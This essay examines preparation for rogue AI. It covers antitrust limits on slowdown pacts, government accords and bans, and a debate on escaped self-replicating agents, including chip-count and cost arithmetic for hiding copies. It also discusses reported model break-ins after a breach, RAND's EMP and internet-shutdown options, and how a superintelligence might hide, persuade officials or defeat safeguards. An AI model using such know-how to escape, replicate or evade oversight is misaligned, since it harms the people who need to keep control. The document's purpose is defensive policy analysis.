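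A private deal might also be illegal. The Sherman Act, the main US competition law, forbids unreasonable restraints of trade. Courts usually weigh an agreement's benefits against its harms, but they treat a few kinds, including price-fixing and bare agreements to restrict output, as illegal whatever the reason for them. The law firm Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* warns that an agreement to slow down could count as a bare restriction on output, in which case a safety argument is unlikely to make it legal. Companies would face much less legal risk if they funded safety research together but each set its own schedule.

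In September 2026, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies had illegally agreed to slow AI development. Stan (2026) reports in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* that the plaintiffs built their complaint from the companies' public statements, including Sam Altman's remark that OpenAI would not wait for a waiver from competition law.

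The companies have asked for an exemption, but the Trump administration dismissed the request as "moat-digging" (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request a ruse. Critics worry that the biggest companies would use safety as an excuse to protect themselves from newcomers. Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, writes that existing law already leaves more room for joint safety work than the companies' request suggests.

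The critics have a good case against a broad exemption, because companies that are legally allowed to agree to make less of something tend to find reasons to do so. Their case is weaker against limits that a government sets and enforces, especially if those limits apply only to the few companies with enough computing power to build the most capable models. Such limits would also reduce the need for the exemption, since companies don't need permission to agree on what the law already requires.

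### What companies and governments have done so far

Amodei's essay, published in September 2026, proposed three steps. Each company would give outside evaluators access similar to what employees have. Companies in democracies would then agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, with government help where the law required it. Democratic governments would then seek an agreement with authoritarian ones. Altman also promised to admit evaluators. Musk supported the essay, but thought that research itself was unlikely to slow and that companies could instead withhold new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Withholding capabilities from the public would do little about a rogue deployment inside a developer, since the company would still be running the model.

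Progress has mostly been on the first step. Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, but Mowshowitz's *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* finds that companies are not giving evaluators the full access they promised, partly to protect intellectual property. Confidential monitoring is supposed to solve this problem. If companies hesitate to show their secrets to evaluators they chose themselves, they will probably be even less willing to show them to a monitor that reports to a competitor.

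On 29 September, President Trump and six AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a term the US government now uses for AI in general. The companies agreed to have internal safety controls, an internal team to check them, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee it all. The accord is voluntary and, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, sets no common auditor or testing method. It may improve safety at each company, but it gives none of them a reliable way to check on the others.

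At the end of November, Anthropic postponed the main training of its next flagship model by at least six weeks, until January. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026) reports that smaller-scale research continued, which will make up for some of the delay. Hours later, OpenAI's leaders proposed flexible limits on how much smarter than humans an AI could become. Anthropic's delay shows that a company can slow down a little alone, but six weeks is much less than the year Larsen and Dean hope to gain.

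### Treaties and bans

Some people want governments to ban the most dangerous AI systems. In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, called for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than the best humans in nearly every field. The ban would last until there was strong public support and "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably". CAIS's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* reported that over 50,000 people had signed, including five Nobel laureates. The text is a statement of principle and doesn't specify who would decide whether scientists had reached a consensus.

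In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. It would outlaw superintelligence and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development, and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI...* (November 2026) objects that the bill would cover systems people already use. The bill has not become law, and Casar's priorities for the next Congress now include a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI.

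A ban would be difficult to pass. According to Wiblin's *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Democrats will hold 56 seats in the new Senate and at least 250 in the House. If they all voted for a bill, they would need only four Republican senators to overcome a filibuster. But Trump opposes binding AI rules, and overriding a veto would take eleven Republican senators and up to 40 Republicans in the House. Wiblin expects modest measures, such as mandatory incident reports and whistleblower protections, to have a better chance. These would also help with detection.

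An international treaty would be harder still. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040: Plan A* proposes an international agreement to pace AI development, and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Soares works, has its own proposal, Plan S. The two governments that matter most, those of the US and China, don't seem interested so far. According to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Trump rejected a slowdown by saying "whoever wins AI wins", and China's state-run *Global Times* called Amodei's plan an attempt to hold China back. However, the two countries have taken steps towards a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). IFP recommends using the US-China talks on AI to prepare ways of verifying a future agreement.

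The United States might be able to start slowing AI development without China. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are six or seven months behind, and would be 13 or 14 months behind if they couldn't learn from American models and methods. If American companies slowed down, Chinese companies would have less to copy, so they would probably slow down too. Lifland and colleagues make a similar argument for beginning with domestic rules, even though their Plan A puts the international agreement first.

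That argument supports a limited slowdown better than a long halt. The less American companies release, the more reason Chinese companies have to do their own research, and a 13-month lead would not protect anyone from a rogue AI that a Chinese developer built after that time. Domestic rules could still give inspectors and auditors practice at checking what AI companies do, and negotiators would need that experience before either country could trust a treaty.

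## The objection that preparation would be insufficient

Hotlines, shutdown powers and food reserves help only if people can still stop the AI system. Some critics think people couldn't, and that planning would therefore waste effort and create a false sense of safety. This objection is stronger the more capable the system is. A few escaped copies of a coding agent would be easier to stop than an AI that has spread through the world's computers, and a superintelligence would be far more dangerous than either.

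### Escaped copies of roughly human ability

In 2024, several AI safety researchers argued online about AI systems that could copy themselves, fund themselves and adapt to obstacles, but were not much smarter than people. Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, of the French AI safety centre CeSIA, started the argument by calling this kind of replication a point of no return.

Segerie argued that if renting a chip costs $1 an hour and an agent can reliably earn more than that, the agent can pay for a second copy of itself, which can pay for a third. Segerie expected the numbers to level off eventually, but thought that people would be unable to get them back to zero, and compared the result to an endemic virus. By then, many people might have downloaded the model, and copies could lie dormant on private computers. Restarting every machine at the big cloud companies would miss those copies, and any one of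 them could start the spread again. Switching off the internet for long enough to find them would gradually starve the cities.

Segerie estimated that self-copying agents able to hide well and resist shutdown would have a 60% chance of setting off a gradual, irreversible loss of control. Segerie did not expect the earliest versions to be hard to stop, let alone to kill everyone. But copies that avoid deletion survive to make more copies, so the population would get better at avoiding deletion, whatever its developers had intended.

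Richard Ngo, then at OpenAI, thought the threat was overrated unless the escaped systems were superintelligent. He expected weaker systems to live on the fringes of society, constantly evading people's attempts to find them. To stay relevant, they would have to improve as fast as the leading companies' models, with far less computing power. If they grew rich enough to matter, they would also have to fool the police and everyone they did business with. Meanwhile, people would be deliberately running millions of other AI systems, some perhaps just as misaligned and doing much more sensitive work.

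Ngo compared escaped agents to North Korea's weapons programme in a world where the United States and China were racing to build something far worse than nuclear weapons. North Korea's programme could do harm, but it would fall further behind as the race went on, and governments with enough political will to end the race could also deal with North Korea. Ngo argued that a world that could pause AI development could likewise throttle escaped agents.

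#### The size of an escaped copy

Some of this disagreement is about how easily a copy could hide, which depends partly on how much hardware it needs. The memory needed to hold a model's weights is roughly the number of weights multiplied by the bytes used to store each one. Participants in the debate guessed that a leading model might need 5 to 10 terabytes. A typical AI server has eight chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each, or 640 gigabytes in total, so a 10-terabyte model needs at least 16 servers. The table uses Segerie's round figure of $1 an hour per chip.

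| Model | Memory for the weights | Minimum hardware | Rent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 billion weights, 1 byte each | 30 gigabytes | 1 chip | $1 an hour, about $9,000 a year |
| 10 trillion weights, half a byte each | 5 terabytes | 8 servers (64 chips) | $64 an hour, about $560,000 a year |
| 10 trillion weights, 1 byte each | 10 terabytes | 16 servers (128 chips) | $128 an hour, about $1.1 million a year |

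A running model also needs memory for the text it is working on, so one estimate in the debate assumed 20 servers for the 10-terabyte model. The servers also have to pass intermediate results to one another, which would limit them to about 30,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) a second over an ordinary data-centre connection, and perhaps half that in practice. At that lower rate, the 20 servers could run about 300 agents at once, each producing 50 tokens a second, for a little over 50 cents an hour per agent.

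An escaped copy of a leading model would therefore need many chips, but it would be cheap to run for the work it could do. Someone who rents 160 chips is fairly easy to notice, if anyone is looking, and a growing population of copies would be even easier to spot. To catch up with a developer that had 100,000 chips, the population would have to double in size ten times, and by then its chips would cost over $160,000 an hour to rent. Small models are much easier to hide, since one chip is enough to run them, but they are less capable.

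Cold Takes' *AI could defeat all of us combined* argues that AI systems with only human-level ability could come to outnumber people and control more resources. By the same arithmetic, a million agents running at once would need over 500,000 chips. Escaped AI systems would struggle to get that many, but companies may well install them on their own initiative. The argument is therefore a better reason to worry about AI systems that people deploy deliberately than about escaped ones, as Ngo also argued.

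#### Limiting the copies and eliminating them

Ryan Greenblatt, who later investigated the Hugging Face breach, agreed with Ngo that replication was not an especially compelling threat by itself. Greenblatt was concerned that escaped agents could hinder a slowdown. If companies stopped improving their models, agents in hiding might carry on, and they could put huge amounts of skilled labour into their own aims. Greenblatt estimated that fairly powerful AI systems in the wild might make a serious attempt to slow down about 20% less likely to work. If the attempt would otherwise have had a 50% chance, that would reduce it to 40%, or to 30% if Greenblatt meant percentage points. Either reduction would be substantial, though well short of a point of no return.

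Hjalmar Wijk, a researcher at METR, thought that people could certainly limit the scale of such agents but would find it hard to eliminate them all. A great many chips are untracked, and some sellers and countries would always ask fewer questions than others. Agents split into many separate groups would be especially hard to root out, as hacker networks and insurgencies have been. Wijk did not think the agents would get nearly as many chips as a well-funded company, and he expected their position to worsen as manufacturers handled newer and better chips more carefully.

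People might also decline to act. One participant put the chance that humanity would hunt down all autonomous AI systems at only about 60%. This participant knew of no law against an AI operating independently if it otherwise behaved legally, and dozens of countries would have to cooperate to remove it. If the agents behaved like thousands of small, law-abiding businesses, anyone proposing drastic measures would have to explain what harm the agents had done.

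Segerie conceded some of the original warning was too strong, but still thought "no return" was fair for an agent that nobody could fully remove. Ngo thought a permanent nuisance, even one that killed some people, was a small problem compared with the benefits of AI. They also disagreed about how the nuisance would develop. Ngo thought evolution was far too slow to compete with deliberate engineering. Segerie replied that human programmers would do much of the engineering by publishing ways to make open models smaller and easier to run on scattered machines.

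#### What has changed since 2024

The debaters mostly pictured agents that would rent their computers. Ngo saw a large gap between renting computers, which many people could do, and the expert hacking that a really dangerous system would need. That gap has narrowed considerably. After the Hugging Face breach in July 2026, Anthropic checked its own recent tests and found three cases in which its models had reached the internet and broken into other organisations, according to Small Wars Journal (2026). Meta, the UK AI Security Institute and a company testing a Chinese model also reported possible rogue behaviour.

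These incidents are better evidence that models can break into other people's computers than that they can get out of a properly sealed test environment. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had all worked with the same Israeli startup, which may have left the test environment connected to the internet by mistake.

A shortage of computing power is less of an obstacle for a rogue AI that can hack, although the owner of 128 hijacked chips would probably notice that they were in use. A participant in the 2024 debate pointed out that a good enough hacker could also steal the leading companies' progress instead of trying to match it. Self-replication also looks more feasible now that researchers have had models copy themselves in experiments.

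Open-weight models have weakened Ngo's argument too, because the best ones are only months behind the leading companies' models. Escaped agents could upgrade by downloading the next release. They would then have an alignment problem, since a new model might not share their aims.

Ngo claims that a world able to slow AI could also limit escaped agents. This has not been tested in practice, and the agents could spread while people were still negotiating a slowdown.

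Even so, the objection fails against copies of a rogue AI with roughly human ability if the aim is to contain them. A plan to delete every copy would probably be insufficient, but keeping the copies few and short of computing power could prevent most of the harm. That would depend on preparations such as checks on who is renting large numbers of chips and the legal authority to disconnect those chips. Containment might not work forever, because as engineers fit the same ability into smaller models, an agent that now needs 16 servers may eventually need only one chip, which will make it much harder to find.

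### A rogue AI spread across the world

*Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer 2025), a RAND paper, considers a much worse emergency. A rogue AI has spread around the world, or soon will, and presents an imminent and catastrophic threat to people and the US government. It may be able to act physically and keep running without human maintenance. The paper examines three ways the United States might respond alone, quickly and with worldwide effect: an electromagnetic pulse, a shutdown of the global internet, and AI tools that would fight the rogue AI. Vermeer told Vox that people "throw out these wild options as viable possibilities" in discussions of such scenarios.

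#### Electromagnetic pulse

The United States would create the pulse by detonating nuclear warheads high above the Earth. Each explosion would briefly produce high voltages in wires and circuits below. The pulse would peak at about 50,000 volts per metre, which would induce 500 volts in an antenna one centimetre long and could destroy small components connected to it. But a windowless building with metal siding would weaken the field tenfold, and big data centres may have similar protection. Vermeer thinks nobody could know how much damage a pulse would do without setting one off.

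Only about 100,000 square kilometres beneath each explosion would receive more than three-quarters of the maximum strength. Covering the contiguous United States at that strength would take roughly 50 to 100 detonations. Covering even a tenth of the world's roughly 150 million square kilometres of land would take about 150 detonations, with pauses of unknown length between them to let the atmosphere recover.

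The pulse might also hurt people more than the AI. Long wires pick up more energy than short ones, so the pulse could wreck the electricity grid while leaving well-shielded chips intact. An AI with backups or protected robots could then carry on, while people would have lost the power, telephones and computers they needed to fight it. The pulse would also look like the start of a nuclear attack to other nuclear powers, which might retaliate. If officials knew which data centres the AI was using, they would do better to cut the electricity to those.

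Suppose a pulse did 30% as much damage as the rogue AI would, and had a one in four chance of stopping it. Using the pulse would be a mistake even if officials were certain the threat was real, because it would prevent only 25% of the AI's damage on average. These numbers are invented, but Vermeer's doubts about whether the pulse would work suggest they aren't especially pessimistic.

#### Internet shutdown

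Shutting down the internet would make it harder for copies of the AI to spread and work together. The internet has no single off switch, because its designers built it to survive the loss of many parts. Vermeer considers attacking the system that directs traffic between networks, attacking the system that turns website names into numerical addresses, and disconnecting cables.

To stop traffic between networks, the US government would need to control nearly all the biggest network companies at once. Most of these companies are probably outside the United States, and there is no official list of them. Automatic systems might also detect and undo the disruption, and a capable AI might set up its own routes through smaller networks.

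The naming system looks easier to attack, but disabling it might not stop a rogue AI. Twelve organisations run its central servers, nine with headquarters in the United States and the others in Sweden, the Netherlands and Japan. If these servers were shut down, most website names would still work for about a day because many networks keep local copies of the directory. A rogue AI may not need names, since a computer can store the numeric addresses that people find hard to remember.

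Physical disconnection would be more robust, but Vermeer thinks nobody could do it completely in a useful amount of time. The internet has over 1,000 exchange points where networks connect, over 600 undersea cables in use or planned, and many private links and satellites. Disabling the 10 to 20 busiest exchanges and some important groups of cables would probably disrupt most traffic. Gruetzemacher makes a similar case for partial shutdowns, which could disrupt a rogue AI even though it would probably keep spreading.

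None of these methods would remove the AI from machines it had already reached. People would have to do that afterwards and organise the work without the internet. Banks, emergency services and the control systems for power and water also rely on the internet. A shutdown might therefore slow people more than the AI, unless responders had already set up another way to communicate.

#### AI tools against the rogue AI

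The third option, fighting the rogue AI with other AI, would do less damage, but the tools do not exist yet. One such tool, "digital vermin", would be simple programs that copy themselves onto as many computers as possible and take up processing power the rogue AI could otherwise use. They would have to evolve quickly enough to survive its attempts to delete them. A kill switch would let their makers shut them down after the crisis, but the rogue AI might find it first.

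A "hunter/killer" AI would instead track the rogue AI from machine to machine and erase it. It would have to be skilled at hacking, strong enough to defeat the rogue AI, and still under human control. Vermeer suspects the last two requirements may be incompatible, since an AI that has to obey restrictions could lose to one that doesn't. A government that removed the restrictions might create a second rogue AI.

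The hunter would have an important advantage, because people could give it whole data centres while the rogue AI would have to steal computing power from scattered machines. Ngo's argument about computing power therefore applies here too, but only if people still control most of the world's chips. Gruetzemacher thinks such tools would be more useful after containment, for removing the surviving copies, because they could not immediately cut off the power or networks that the rogue AI depended on.

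| Option | Could the US do it alone? | Harm to people | Main reason it might fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Electromagnetic pulse** | Yes, in principle, though worldwide coverage might take hundreds of warheads | Loss of electricity and communications, and possibly nuclear war | Shielding protects the data centres |
| **Internet shutdown** | Partly, and most easily by attacking the naming system | Severe disruption of banking, infrastructure and emergency services | The AI finds other routes, or survives on machines it already occupies |
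| **AI tools** | Yes, if somebody had built them | Probably less, unless people lost control of the tools | The rogue AI beats them |

#### What Vermeer's assessment implies

Vermeer concludes that existing tools may not be effective. AI tools look relatively promising but are highly speculative, and even combining all three options might not be enough. Vermeer adds that if we have no good way to end such a crisis, we had better make sure it never happens. Critics of preparation can fairly cite this conclusion, especially as it comes from an organisation that takes emergency planning seriously.

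But Vermeer considered only measures that one country could take at short notice. That excluded anything needing long international negotiations, and Vermeer also set aside local measures such as cutting the power to particular data centres. If governments had made arrangements before the crisis, many of them could take local measures at once, with less damage and probably a better chance of success. Vermeer recommends this kind of planning. The assessment is therefore evidence against waiting for the emergency and then taking drastic action.

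Vermeer did not assess whether the coordinated alternative would work. Gruetzemacher warns that even a large shutdown of data centres and networks would work only if the authorities could find and control the machines the AI depends on, which may not be possible if it has spread to home computers and phones. Governments would need to check whether they could do this long before they relied on it, for example by practising a regional shutdown and seeing what kept running.

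The objection is right that last-minute solutions would be insufficient against a rogue AI spread across the world, but it is unclear whether early, coordinated preparation would be too. Much depends on when people notice the AI. A hundred governments acting together could probably do a lot about an AI that had reached a few cloud companies, but much less about one that already ran their power grids and telephones.

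### Superintelligence

#### Yudkowsky and Soares's case for a halt

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares think a superintelligence would beat any defence. In their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the chapter on a conflict between humanity and a superintelligence is called "We'd Lose". Its online supplement, *Resources for Chapter 6*, calls trying to counter or contain such an AI "a dicey affair".

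A chess program protects its queen because doing so helps it win, and Yudkowsky and Soares are willing to call this wanting to win. Lawfare explains that they expect any mind trained to succeed to develop wants in this sense, and AI companies to have trouble controlling which wants it develops. Humans are an example of how this can go wrong, because we crave ice cream and Doritos. According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025), losing control is therefore the default result of building superhuman AI.

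The AI could harm people without hating them. *If Anyone Builds It Everyone Dies, a semi-outsider review* compares people to wolves that lose their habitat to new suburbs, built by developers who never think about them. Nobody can tell how close we are to building such an AI, so a company might build one by accident while trying to automate office work. By the time the AI made the danger obvious, it would be too late to fight it.

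Emergency planning could fail because every response begins with somebody noticing a problem, and a superintelligence that expected a response would have good reason to hide until none could succeed. The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?* describes a story by Yudkowsky and Soares in which an AI releases an apparently mild virus that causes hundreds of rare cancers. People then turn to the AI for cures. The authorities respond to the attack by giving the AI more power, so a plan for disconnecting rogue AI would never come into effect.

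Yudkowsky and Soares stress that the story is only an illustration. They argue that a superintelligence would win without claiming to know how, just as a weak chess player can be sure of losing to a grandmaster without knowing which moves will decide the game. They therefore want to act before an emergency begins. According to Astral Codex Ten, they propose an immediate ban on all research into making AI more capable, to be lifted only in some distant future when the prospects look better.

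The chess comparison leaves out the resources each side starts with. A grandmaster with only a king will lose to almost anyone who knows the rules, because skill can't make up for every disadvantage. A superintelligence would also need computers, electricity and ways to affect the physical world. Yudkowsky and Soares disagree with their more hopeful critics mainly about whether people could keep enough of these out of its reach.

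#### The RAND hypothesis

In *Can Humans Devise Practical Safeguards That Are Reliable Against an Artificial Superintelligent Agent?*, Vermeer and Heitzenrater hypothesise that reliable safeguards against a superintelligence are feasible, though they don't claim that perfect defence is possible. Even a superintelligence would have to obey the laws of physics and mathematics, so engineers might be able to build defences that depend on those laws instead of on outsmarting the attacker.

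Vermeer and Heitzenrater borrow the method for securing ordinary computers. It starts with a threat model, an exact description of what the attacker can do. Engineers then choose "primitives", basic building blocks that rest on mathematics or physics, and combine them according to rules called protocols. They also need working practices that people will follow. Vermeer and Heitzenrater expect to find primitives in the limits on computation, information and the manipulation of the physical world.

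In one example, a superintelligence called AIvan is trying to read a message from Alice to Bob. If AIvan can find the secret keys stored on Alice's computer, she moves them offline. If AIvan might pick up stray signals from her equipment, she shields it. Later she switches to encryption designed to withstand quantum computers. In the most extreme case, AIvan has invented new physics, so Alice and Bob use a one-time pad, a random key that is as long as the message and used only once.

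A one-time pad is a good example of a limit that intelligence does not help with. Suppose AIvan intercepts three encrypted letters. One possible key turns them into "YES", another into "RUN", and there is a key for every other combination of three letters. All the keys are equally likely, so the encrypted letters give AIvan no information about which message Alice sent. In symbols,

P(message | encrypted text) = P(message)

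The encrypted text doesn't change how likely each possible message is, however much computing power AIvan has. AIvan would do better to steal the key or persuade somebody to hand it over.

Vermeer and Heitzenrater accept that an AI could get around technical security through people. They answer that persuasion might fail or expose the AI, and that a system can require several people to approve an action. Suppose AIvan has a 50% chance of persuading any one official. If five must all agree, and their decisions are independent, its chance falls to about 3%. If its chance with each official is 90%, it would persuade all five about 59% of the time. But their decisions may not be independent, because the same forged order could fool all five.

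AIvan could also try repeatedly, and fifty attempts with a 3% chance each would give it about an 80% chance of succeeding at least once. The safeguard is much stronger if the first official who refuses also raises the alarm and somebody acts on it. So even the technical defences would need an emergency response. Vermeer and Heitzenrater similarly describe their aim as making attacks more costly and easier to detect, which would give people time to respond.

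#### Limits on prediction

Chaos might also limit an AI's abilities. *The Power of Intelligence* argues that some tasks have a "low ceiling", meaning that even a superintelligence could not do them very well. In a chaotic system such as the weather, small measurement errors grow exponentially. If the error in a forecast doubles every two days, measuring everything a thousand times more accurately keeps the forecast useful for only about 20 more days.

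A takeover plan that depended on the exact behaviour of millions of people might face a similar problem. This somewhat supports Gruetzemacher's idea that people could protect themselves by making a takeover harder to plan. But an AI could adjust its plan as events unfolded, just as sailors cross oceans by adjusting to weather they couldn't forecast a month ahead.

#### Barten's criticism

Otto Barten, who runs the non-profit Existential Risk Observatory, replied that the safeguards RAND found promising have already failed against human attackers. The Stuxnet computer worm reached Iranian nuclear equipment that was not connected to the internet. Shielded rooms and encryption don't help if somebody tricks the people who have access. A limit on how much data an AI can send may be useless if the AI needs to send very little.

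The last example shows that a safeguard can work against one attack and fail against another. An AI limited to sending one megabyte a second would need almost four months to copy 10 terabytes of weights out of a building, but it could send a persuasive email in a fraction of a second. Barten is right that a list of respectable security measures isn't a defence until somebody explains which attack each one would stop.

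Barten also doubts that there would be enough time. RAND's approach requires engineers to test and retest each safeguard, which might take years, while AI could become superintelligent much faster. Barten imagines an AI that kills 1% of the world's population to frighten everyone else into obeying. To prevent even that, people would have to secure nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, food and water supplies, nuclear power stations and self-driving cars. They would also need the political will to do it before most leaders were convinced of the danger. An AI that invented a new kind of weapon could get around all these safeguards.

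Barten nevertheless thinks the approach deserves more work. When Yudkowsky played an AI trying to talk human guards into letting it out of a "box", he often succeeded, but some guards refused. Unlike aligning one company's models, making the world able to withstand attacks by a superintelligence would protect it from everyone's AI, including one built by a careless company or a hostile government.

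#### How much hardening could achieve

Gruetzemacher has tried to turn the RAND hypothesis into a programme of work. Experts would list the ways an AI could make it impossible for people to regain control, then block them one at a time, so that regaining control would be possible, even if it took extreme sacrifices. For instance, robots might stop working unless their hardware was regularly authorised by a system under human control. Inspectors could track equipment for engineering viruses, which might have made the attack in Yudkowsky and Soares's story harder.

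Gruetzemacher concedes that it is unclear which organisation could manage all this, and that many of the measures would achieve little unless countries worldwide adopted them. The list of measures would also have to be nearly complete. If there were 100 independent ways for an AI to take over, and the defence against each had a 99% chance of being sound, the chance that all the defences were sound would be 37%.

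Defenders could still benefit from the AI's uncertainty. Suppose exactly one of the 100 defences is unsound and the AI doesn't know which. If it tries them in random order, and each failure carries a 10% chance of discovery, it has only about a 10% chance of finding the gap undetected. A superintelligence would presumably choose much better than at random, or wait until it knew where the gap was. Its uncertainty helps defenders only if it has to experiment in ways that people can detect, and people can stop it when they do. Nobody has a superintelligence to test this on, so it is hard to be confident either way.

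For now, Yudkowsky and Soares have the better argument about an emergency response. Their opponents have a hypothesis and some sensible engineering principles, and it would be reckless to build a superintelligence expecting these to contain it. But Yudkowsky and Soares's argument is much less persuasive as a reason to neglect coordination, because the halt they want would need an enormous amount of it.

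### What the objection rules out

The objection holds against plans to fight an escaped superintelligence, or to stop a globally distributed AI with an electromagnetic pulse or an improvised internet shutdown, but not against preparations to contain escaped copies of an AI with roughly human ability.

Preparation could still be harmful if it made people overconfident. Suppose a response plan would prevent disaster in one out of five emergencies. If the plan led companies to take more risks, and emergencies became 30% more common as a result, there would be about 4% more disasters than with no plan. None of the researchers discussed here offers evidence that this would happen, and a plan that made companies more cautious would make emergencies less common. Governments can reduce the risk of overconfidence by stating publicly which emergencies their plans would not cover, starting with superintelligence.

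## The objection that preparation diverts effort from technical safety work

Critics can argue that even a response plan that would work is a poor use of effort, because the people who write it could perhaps have helped to make AI systems safe in the first place.

Critics can also argue that preparation would make the danger worse. If AI companies believed that somebody could contain a rogue AI, they might take bigger risks, a problem economists call moral hazard. If the public paid for containment, companies could keep the profits from a risky system and leave everyone else with the cost of its failures. Moving money back to technical work would reduce the opportunity cost of preparation, but it wouldn't make companies pay for the damage they cause.

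### What technical work could lose

Some of the best support for the opportunity-cost argument comes from people who want more preparation. Mengesha, who described the "coordination gap", concedes that prevention matters most for existential risk. In a report on emergencies, Somani and colleagues also ask developers, outside researchers and government AI institutes to "prioritise safety and alignment measures". If an engineer could either study alignment or help a ministry plan a shutdown, that advice seems to favour alignment.

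Attendees of the 2026 Summit on Existential Security, a meeting of prominent people in AI safety and related fields, broadly agreed that AI safety was short of talent rather than funding. Yet when 58 of them picked up to three kinds of work that most deserved significantly more resources, only 15% chose technical safety research, which came tenth out of 14 options. Advocacy and policy were near the top. Many attendees share a particular outlook, so this is weak evidence of what AI researchers in general think. Still, the answers suggest that technical work isn't obviously the most neglected.

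Political attention is also limited. Lawfare describes how the G7, a group of rich democracies, began with enthusiasm for AI, grew more worried about safety, and now talks mostly about prosperity again. A minister who spends one afternoon a month on AI safety may have to choose between working on a response plan and improving testing standards.

But the amount of attention isn't fixed. Founders Pledge, a charity that advises donors, argues that the field "has not yet built the political and organizational infrastructure" to protect and use what it has. One of its grants gives the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, $100,000 for opinion polls and press work. The centre also studies gaps in how the British government would handle a loss of control. If the press work succeeds, ministers may find time for both subjects.

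### How the field divides its effort

In the table, the "other" column covers all non-technical work, of which planning for rogue AI is only a small part.

| | Technical safety | Other |
|---|---|---|
| Full-time staff at AI safety organisations, 2022 | about 300 | about 100 |
| Full-time staff at AI safety organisations, 2025 | about 600 | about 500 |
| Grants in 2023 | $24.6 million | $18.4 million (governance) |
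| British research programmes | £27 million (alignment) | up to £8.5 million (resilience) |

The staff numbers are rough, and they leave out many people in universities and companies whose safety work goes by other names. Non-technical staff increased fivefold in three years, but technical staff also doubled. Policy work therefore didn't stop technical work from growing, although technical work might have grown faster without it.

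The grant figures come from *A genealogy of AI safety*, which traces the field through 323 documented events. Governance grants rose about 46-fold in five years, from $0.4 million in 2018. The database divides policy and support work into governance, field-building and disclosure norms, with no separate category for emergency preparation. That category would probably be small. The Transformative Futures Institute, for example, where Gruetzemacher works on managing loss of control, had the equivalent of about four full-time staff in 2025.

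Grant totals also leave out what AI companies spend themselves. Interpretability received about $1 million in the grants recorded, but researchers published about 37 times as much on it as one would expect from that sum, presumably because companies and universities paid for most of the work. A company's decisions can therefore matter more than a donor's. In July 2023, OpenAI promised a new alignment team 20% of its computing power over four years, and in May 2024 it disbanded the team. Emergency planning would be unlikely to divert that much effort from technical safety work.

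In 2024 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, one of the oldest groups in the field, moved from technical research to communications and policy. But it now campaigns for a halt to AI development, so its move is not much evidence that work on response plans draws researchers away from alignment.

The British government has offered more money for alignment than for resilience. In May 2024, the UK government's *Tech Secretary unveils £8.5 million research funding set to break new grounds* announced an £8.5 million resilience programme for research on how society could adapt to AI. The first 20 projects received up to £200,000 each, or at most £4 million in total, according to UK AISI's *Strengthening AI resilience*. The alignment programme offers up to £1 million per project, according to UK AISI's *The Alignment Project*. The UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international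 coalition to safeguard AI development* reported that by February 2026 the alignment programme had £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI, and had chosen 60 projects in eight countries. The two programmes began at different times and one includes company money, so the difference is only a rough guide to the government's priorities.

A much larger sum could change the balance. *Update on the OpenAI Foundation* (Taylor, 2026) said that OpenAI's non-profit foundation would invest at least $1 billion within a year in four programmes, including AI resilience. By June 2026, the foundation was finalising more than $130 million in resilience grants, according to *Resilience in the age of AI* (Zaremba). *OpenAI's quiet co-founder steps out* (Heath, 2026) calls the foundation's plans a $25 billion bet on resilience, but that money is also for curing diseases.

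Besides preparation for rogue AI, the foundation's idea of resilience covers engineered pandemics, cyberattacks, the effects of AI on young people, and the safety of AI models. Part of the resilience budget will therefore pay for technical safety work, including alignment research.

So far, preparation for rogue AI seems too small to have diverted much effort from technical safety work. That could change if governments and foundations suddenly hired a few hundred people for it, since many of them might come from the small group who could also do technical safety work.

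### Where the two kinds of work compete and where they don't

Much of the preparation would be done by people who would not otherwise study alignment, such as hospital managers storing extra generator fuel. RAND compares building resilience to AI with civil defence and with preparations for terrorism after 9/11, to which individuals, companies, infrastructure operators and every level of government could contribute.

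This reply is weaker for the more technical parts of a response. Somebody has to work out from an agent's logs whether it is malfunctioning or trying to escape, and the people who can do that are also useful to AI companies. Wojciech Zaremba, a co-founder of OpenAI who started the team behind its reasoning models, left that kind of research in March 2026 and now runs the OpenAI Foundation's resilience programme. Whether his move was a loss to safety depends partly on what he would otherwise have done, since much of his earlier work made AI more capable.

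Some work also serves both preparation and technical safety. Somani and colleagues say that containment needs advances in technical safety because ordinary firewalls and malware detection may not be enough. Better monitoring of agents could stop an AI before it escapes a company's systems, and help responders find its copies if it does escape. Some engineering projects also serve both purposes. The *AI safety funder bulletin* lists off-switches and hardware-level controls among the priorities of Jaan Tallinn, a major donor to AI safety. Building an off-switch into a chip is technical work, but the switch is only useful in an emergency if somebody has the authority to use it.

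Another reply, from Gruetzemacher, is that resilience is "politically tractable and immediately actionable", while a pause in AI development is contentious and nobody knows how to solve alignment. If a campaign for a pause would fail anyway, its supporters would give up little by asking for food reserves instead.

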